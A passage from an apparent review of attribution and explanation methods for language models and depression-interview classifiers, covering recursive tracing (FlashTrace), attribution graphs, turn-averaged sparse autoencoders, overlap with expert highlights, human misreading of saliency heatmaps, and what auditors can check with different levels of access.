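The same problem occurs within a single response when a model writes pages of reasoning before its answer. The answer depends directly on the last few steps, so those steps get most of the attribution. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a retrieval question. When the model answered directly, the input received 19% of the attribution, and 26% of the relevant input words ranked in the top tenth. When it reasoned first, these figures fell to 7% and 9%. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how large the problem usually is.

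Their method, FlashTrace, first explains the answer. It then explains the reasoning, giving more weight to the parts that mattered most to the answer. If A⁽⁰⁾, A⁽¹⁾ and A⁽²⁾ are the scores that successive passes give to the input, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares left in the reasoning after the first two passes, the final scores are

A = A⁽⁰⁾ + ρ₀A⁽¹⁾ + ρ₀ρ₁A⁽²⁾ + …

Suppose a model reads an interview, writes out its reasoning and answers "depressed". The first pass gives 90% of the attribution to the reasoning and 2% to the participant's statement about a diagnosis. The second pass, which explains the reasoning, gives that statement 25%. The statement's final score is 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.25, more than ten times its first-pass score.

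FlashTrace is fast because it explains a whole passage at once. Attention adds together contributions from earlier words, so the method can sum a word's attention weights over the passage before doing the slow part of the calculation. FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds on a 5,000-token passage, while the fastest earlier method took more than 38 minutes.

The clearest test of restatement used chains of assignments, in which one variable takes its value from another, hidden in unrelated text. FlashTrace placed 51–76% of the relevant words in the top tenth of its ranking, compared with at most 25% for the other methods. But recursion, which traces evidence back through the model's reasoning, may not explain FlashTrace's advantage elsewhere. On a set of multi-step questions, Pan and colleagues deleted the top-ranked words in stages and averaged the model's remaining confidence, so a lower score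 is better. FlashTrace scored 0.127 without recursion, 0.128 with one extra pass and 0.133 with three, while the best earlier method scored 0.146.

One likely explanation is that this test depends only on how the input words rank against each other. If 90% of the attribution goes to the reasoning but the remaining 10% ranks the input words correctly, the map still passes the test. However, a map that plots the input and the reasoning on one scale would make the input look almost irrelevant.

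Other researchers follow every path of influence instead of running a fixed number of passes. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, record the direct influence of each piece of text on each later piece in a matrix A, then compute A + A² + A³ + …. The second term covers paths with one intermediate step, and the third covers paths with two. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, argues that FlashTrace's small number of passes still gives the original evidence too little credit. In the interview example, if the second pass left 60% of its attribution in the reasoning, 54% of the total would remain there.

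Adding up all the paths requires strong assumptions. Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero, so evidence against an answer disappears at every step. They also assume that influence passes in fixed proportions. Suppose a summary gets half its score from a diagnosis and half from a home address. If an answer used only the diagnosis, the method would still give the address half of the summary's credit, unless it split the summary into smaller pieces.

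Liang and colleagues avoid this step by explaining the reasoning and the answer together, so an input word gets credit for its effect on the reasoning without anyone tracing that effect back from the answer. On the multi-step questions, their method scored 0.070 on the same deletion test, compared with 0.128 for FlashTrace. Their approach seems better for finding what influenced the whole response, but it doesn't identify which intermediate step carried a particular fact into the answer.

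### Features that describe a whole turn

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) describes the model's internal activity during each turn, whereas the methods above all score pieces of text. It uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks this activity down into a small number of active features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable pattern, such as numerical reasoning. SAEs usually analyse one token at a time, but here the activity is first averaged over a turn, so a turn has about the same number of features whether it contains five words or five hundred.

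Averaging features over each turn makes a long conversation much easier to map. For ten turns totalling 250 tokens, a graph of how the features influence each other would have about 5,000 points instead of 128,000. Averaging also removes detail. When a language model had to match a list of features to the right text among ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with the best token-level list. But the turn-averaged features were judged to describe a turn's general characteristics more fully in 88% of pairwise comparisons. They are better suited to describing tone or topic than to identifying one decisive word.

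Der and colleagues tested the graphs with 12 paragraphs of instructions and eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. Every question raised its paragraph's share of the attribution above the share with a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For example, a message from a distressed user raised the crisis-line paragraph's share from 6.2% to 7.2%. The opening paragraph, about the assistant's identity, had 20% even with the neutral question. The raw shares would therefore be a poor guide to which instruction mattered, and the comparison with a neutral question is essential.

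Their main case study is a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refuses a user's requests, later complies, and finally produces repetitive, meaningless text. The researchers traced that last response back to features in earlier turns, including one for attempts to get around the model's safety rules. A token-level version had no such feature and gave no coherent explanation. The example shows how a turn-level map could help investigate a gradual change in behaviour. But the researchers chose the conversation and assembled the final graph by hand from about 1,300 points, so they could have overlooked other explanations.

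They also checked whether the links predicted the effect of altering a feature. For the strongest links, the predicted direction was almost always right, but the predicted size became less accurate as conversations grew from two turns to six. The turn-averaged graphs were the least accurate of the three kinds they tested. Their accuracy at 14 turns, or in an interview with a hundred, is unknown.

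### Tracing evidence through an interview

In a depression interview, a follow-up question can reveal an earlier answer. If the model's input includes both speakers, a flat map may mark a question about therapy and miss the earlier "yes" about a diagnosis. Recursive tracing could recover that "yes" by first explaining the label, then explaining each marked question by the turns before it.

The method's first pass would have to explain a label instead of a piece of text, for example by deleting turns. Later passes would need a language model that can score how strongly earlier turns predict a question. The depression graph network can't do this because it doesn't predict text.

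The stopping rule would have to change too. Tokengeist stops at turns written by the user, but in an interview both speakers may be human. A researcher could trace back through the interviewer's questions and stop at the participant's answers. But the answers also depend on the questions, so a trace that continued through the answers could run back to the start of the interview. The researcher therefore has to choose what counts as a source.

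A more basic problem is that the language model would be explaining another speaker's questions. It may link a therapy question to an earlier "yes", although the interviewer asked everybody that question or was responding to a long pause. Changing the answer and checking whether the follow-up changed would give stronger evidence. Nobody can do that with a recorded human interview, but it might be possible with automatic interviewers like the one in some E-DAIC sessions.

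Tracing evidence back to earlier turns can also hide a model's shortcut. A model given only the interviewer's turns never receives the participant's "yes", so a map that traced its output to that answer would identify where the information came from but misstate what the model used. A useful map would separate the turns that the output depends on directly from the earlier turns that led to them.

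Tang and colleagues leave ordinary dialogue without tools to future work. In their benchmark, long chains nearly always pass through tool calls, and the passages are mostly specific facts such as IDs, dates and amounts, which are easy to follow from one turn to the next. The connection between "I'm tired all day" and a later question about coping is much looser. Ellie's fixed prompts would be a good first test because the same follow-ups recur across many interviews. People could mark the answer that led to each follow-up, and researchers could check whether recursive tracing finds that answer more often than picking the participant's previous answer does.

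## What human readers can and cannot check

Deletion tests, planted evidence and recursive tracing all require running a model, but clinicians and auditors often have only the transcript and the map. They can still compare the map with their own reading of the interview, and many evaluations of explanations rely on this kind of comparison.

### Overlap with experts' highlights

In the usual test, experts mark the passages that justify a text's label, and researchers measure how far the model's highlights overlap with theirs. Suppose a clinician marks five turns in a 60-turn interview, and the map marks four, including three of the clinician's. Precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5 and F1 is 0.67. Four turns picked at random would include an average of 0.33 turns that the clinician marked, so the map does far better than chance.

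The test measures a map's plausibility, not its faithfulness to the model, since a program that searched the transcript for words about sleep, fatigue and sadness could get the same F1 score without using the model.

Low overlap is harder to interpret. Clinicians looking for signs of depression would mostly mark the participant's words, which the interviewer-only networks never received, so a faithful map of such a network would barely overlap with their marks. The therapy question that Watawana and colleagues found in their maps is useful because a clinician would not count it as a symptom. An explanation method adjusted to agree better with clinicians might stop showing it.

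Combining the overlap test with a deletion test separates some of these cases.

| Overlap with experts | Effect of deleting the highlighted turns | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Large | The model relies on evidence that experts also recognise |
| High | Small | The map looks right, but the model doesn't need those turns or can find the same facts elsewhere |
| Low | Large | The model relies on a shortcut, or on real evidence that the experts left unmarked |
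| Low | Small | The map is wrong, or other turns repeat what it marks |

The experts' marks also vary. For *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (2025), three trained annotators independently summarised the symptoms in DAIC-WOZ interviews. Their agreement was 0.71 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.84 after they reworked 9 of the 47 dialogues until those reached a required level of agreement, so 0.71 better reflects how much independent readers differ. The annotators could also consult the participants' questionnaire scores, which probably made their summaries more alike.

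### Expert highlights in cancer reports

Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, studied expert highlights on a much larger scale. They used 128,649 pathology reports from cancer registries in three US states, each labelled with one of 69 sites where a cancer can start. Specialists checking an automatic coding system had made 99,125 highlights. When they disagreed with the system's first choice, they entered the correct site and marked the text that supported it. The highlights may therefore be unusual, because they come from reports that an earlier model got wrong. Highlights in the training reports average 14 words, about 4% of a report.

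The researchers trained two classifiers on different versions of this text. One was a Longformer already trained on medical writing, and the other added attention over both words and phrases. The researchers tested every trained version on the same 22,012 whole reports.

| Training text | Longformer: accuracy | Longformer: macro F1 | With phrase attention: accuracy | With phrase attention: macro F1 |
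|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights only | 0.801 | 0.437 | 0.780 | 0.426 |
| Reports without the highlights | 0.881 | 0.553 | 0.900 | 0.579 |
| Whole reports | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| Whole reports plus highlights | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| Whole reports plus as many new reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

Adding 96,679 highlights as extra training examples raised accuracy by less than half a point, while adding the same number of new reports raised it by 0.8 to 1.8 points. The difference is not surprising, since a report has over 40 times as many words as a highlight, and the highlights came from reports already in the training set. Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports if the aim is accuracy.

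Removing the passages that specialists had highlighted as evidence in the reports barely lowered accuracy. Macro F1 fell slightly more, which suggests that the passages help with rare cancers. The rest of the report evidently contains enough information for a model to learn from, whether that is further medical description or some accident of the data. A faithful keyword map of such a model could therefore look very different from the specialists' highlights.

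The highlights-only models did worst, but they were trained on passages of about 14 words and then tested on classifying reports averaging 549 words. This mismatch may explain part of their poor performance, so the result is weak evidence that the highlights leave out essential information.

Metzner and colleagues checked how often the words with the most attention fell inside the highlights in 2,446 test reports. Overlap was highest for the model trained on reports plus highlights. Adding new reports instead of highlights produced a similar overlap for word attention but a lower one for phrase attention. The model trained only on highlights had the lowest overlap, so training on expert evidence alone did not teach it to find that evidence in a full report. The researchers acknowledge the dispute over whether attention explains a model's output. They did not delete the high-attention words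 to see whether the output changed, so the higher overlap shows that the explanation is more plausible but not whether it is faithful.

This overlap test is also a weak check of position. The researchers lost the exact location of each highlight when preparing the data, so they counted every occurrence of the same text in the report. About one in six training highlights is only one or two words long, and a phrase that short could easily occur several times. To check whether a map locates the evidence in a conversation, annotators would need to record the turn as well as the words.

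Sufficiency was an unreliable measure of the highlights' quality. Metzner and colleagues, who score it so that higher is better, tried discarding highlights that scored below 0.2 or below 0.817. The plain Longformer's macro F1 was 0.571 with all the highlights, 0.586 with the lower cutoff and 0.580 with the higher one. With phrase attention, the scores were 0.617, 0.620 and 0.610. When they added highlights for only ten common cancers, the effects were erratic. For thyroid cancer, adding 500 highlights chosen with the higher cutoff raised the phrase-attention model's F1 from 0.307 to 0.377, but adding 1,000 lowered it to 0.089. Thyroid scores were unstable anyway, since the plain Longformer's F1 was 0 without any highlights.

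Sufficiency was also higher for common cancers than for rare ones. Metzner and colleagues think this reflects the model's greater confidence about classes it has seen often, since there is little reason to expect specialists to mark rare cancers less carefully. A low score may therefore mean the model hasn't learned to use a good highlight. A clinician's marks in a depression interview could score low for the same reason, particularly if the participant describes an uncommon symptom.

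### How people read highlighted words

Even a faithful map can mislead if readers misjudge the scores. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from English online reviews, with the words shaded in red. The shading supposedly showed what mattered to a model that classified reviews as positive or negative. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

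The shades were random, so a word's length and meaning were unrelated to its score. Shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should, but other features also mattered. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area. They were lower in longer sentences and higher for words with strong positive or negative meanings. They also rose as participants worked through the 150 sentences, and depended on how a word's shade ranked against the others in its sentence.

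Some comments show participants relying on their own sense of what matters instead of what influenced the model. One gave a red full stop a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter. A clinician may discount a strong mark on "um" in the same way, even though a shortcut might involve a meaningless word like this.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and then with 60 new participants and real scores from integrated gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. Sentence length, the order of presentation and a word's rank within its sentence each affected them in two. Emotional meaning had an effect only in the first study, though the German study did not test it.

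The third study also compared two corrections with the ordinary shading. Bars beside the text, all the same width and scale, removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the colours to offset the predicted errors removed the effect of presentation order but produced a different word-length bias. Neither correction removed most of the other effects. Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars to stop participants from judging words relative to their neighbours' scores, but the bars did not.

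Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, studied adjacent words more closely. They showed 150 Wikipedia sentences to 100 crowdworkers, of whom 64 saw random scores and 36 saw Shapley-based scores from a real model. Word length and presentation order again had an effect, but sentence length had no significant effect with random scores.

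The shading of neighbouring words could raise or lower a word's importance rating. With random scores, a strongly shaded "New" tended to make a moderately shaded "York" seem more important, because the two form a phrase. A strongly shaded but unrelated neighbour made a word seem less important by contrast. With the model's own scores, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right instead. Jacovi and colleagues present their study as proof that such effects exist in one common setting, and advise others to test their own displays.

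### Reading a heatmap of a long transcript

Both studies used laypeople and single sentences, so nobody knows how large the effects are for a clinician reading an hour of dialogue. These effects are still a good reason to design the display carefully. When two words have the same score, "diagnosed" may look more important than "sad" because it is longer, and "hopeless" may look more important than "cope" because the reader already associates it with depression. In a highlighted phrase such as "go to therapy", the shade of one word may change how the reader judges the next.

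If the software scales the colours separately for each interview, the strongest word always appears in full red, even when it barely affected the output. All interviews should therefore use the same colour scale, preferably with a number or bar for each turn. If a clinician reviews 40 maps, those of depressed and control participants should be in mixed order, because otherwise a gradual shift in the clinician's ratings could look like a difference between the groups.

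Timeline maps leave out the words, so word length doesn't affect how the map looks. But then the reader can't check whether a bright patch marks a participant's account of insomnia or an interviewer's "how", so each patch should link to its turn in the conversation.

### Passages and graphs offered as explanations

Some recent depression systems present whole passages as explanations, which are easier to read than scattered keywords. *Explainable Depression Detection in Clinical Interviews with Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes one called RED. For each of the eight PHQ-8 topics, a language model writes a query suited to the participant's background, and the system retrieves matching passages one at a time until the model classifies them as sufficient. The system then adds general knowledge about social situations, and a language model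 predicts depression from the passages and this knowledge.

RED has one advantage over a map made afterwards because its final prediction uses the retrieved passages instead of the whole interview, so the interview evidence for that step must be among them. However, the model may ignore some passages or rely on the added knowledge. The choice of passages also depends on a profile drawn from the whole interview, so text outside them can influence the result indirectly.

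Zhang and colleagues tested RED's retrieval against passages that human annotators had marked in an earlier study of psychiatric expertise. With ten passages and personalised queries, RED had 87% precision and 80% recall. A language model asked directly for evidence had 30% precision and 59% recall. The researchers attribute its low precision to invented evidence, but citing real passages that the annotators hadn't marked would lower it too.

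They therefore tested agreement with people, but not faithfulness. A simple test of faithfulness would be to delete each retrieved passage in turn and rerun the final step. Their one case study shows why this matters, because RED correctly classified a participant who scored exactly 10 on the questionnaire but got only four of the eight item scores right. The correct label could have come partly from errors that cancelled out.

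Vyalla and colleagues offer a different kind of explanation with their graph-based classifier. When a participant expresses a symptom, such as hopelessness, a separate module ranks nearby utterances by how likely they are to have triggered it. The researchers train this module on annotated triggers after training the classifier, and it doesn't affect the prediction. Even a perfect ranking would therefore identify what triggered the symptom without showing what the classifier relied on.

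The module's results are better evidence that it learned something with a window of ten utterances on each side than with three, although Vyalla and colleagues treat the wider window's lower scores as a loss of precision. With three on each side, the module ranked an annotated trigger first in 46% of cases and among the top five in 99%. That window has at most six candidates, so if one is the trigger, a random order would put it in the top five at least 83% of the time. With ten on each side, chance falls to 25%, and the module still achieved 96%. Both windows also include later utterances, which can't have triggered an earlier one.

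The researchers don't identify the annotators, so these scores don't establish agreement with clinicians or faithfulness. Their main classifier also joins each answer to the question before it, so a highlighted utterance doesn't show which speaker's words mattered. Their comparison of classifiers with and without the questions is a more useful check. Before they added information about personality, leaving out the questions lowered macro F1 from 0.873 to 0.869 on DAIC-WOZ and from 0.694 to 0.659 on E-DAIC. On these small samples, the classifier could apparently do nearly as well without Ellie's words, though this doesn't show how much it used them when it had them.

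Readers' preferences are another common measure. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses written and visual reports to explain why a system flags a customer-service user as a possible chatbot. About 70% of the people surveyed preferred these reports to ordinary attribution scores. The researchers separately measured how much the top features affected the predictions.

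### From the map to the model

Without running any software, a clinician with the map and transcript can check who said the marked words, whether "tired" refers to fatigue or to a long drive, and whether the recording matches the transcript. They would also notice that a question about therapy mainly reveals past treatment. If the map marks that question in many interviews, either the model relies on it or the map is wrong. In both cases, nobody should use the map to justify a prediction until someone has tested the model.

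A map with no suspicious marks doesn't rule out a problem, because the model may reach the same diagnosis from an unmarked follow-up or from several weak cues below the map's threshold. How much an auditor can determine depends on the access they have.

| Access | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|
| Map and transcript | Who said the marked words? Is the transcript correct? Should this question matter? |
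| Permission to run altered transcripts | Does the output depend on the marked turns? Do other turns supply the same facts? |
| The model's internal values | Do gradients or attention give a similar ranking? What changes when attention is frozen? |
| Training data and the ability to retrain | Does the map change when the labels are shuffled? Does the method find planted evidence? |

To test the therapy question, the auditor needs only permission to run altered transcripts. Before seeing the map, the clinician would list the questions that shouldn't affect the result, so that the colours can't influence the choice. The auditor would then delete those questions and compare the effect with that of deleting random interviewer turns. Questions that the map leaves unmarked should stay on the list, because a map can also fail by missing a shortcut.
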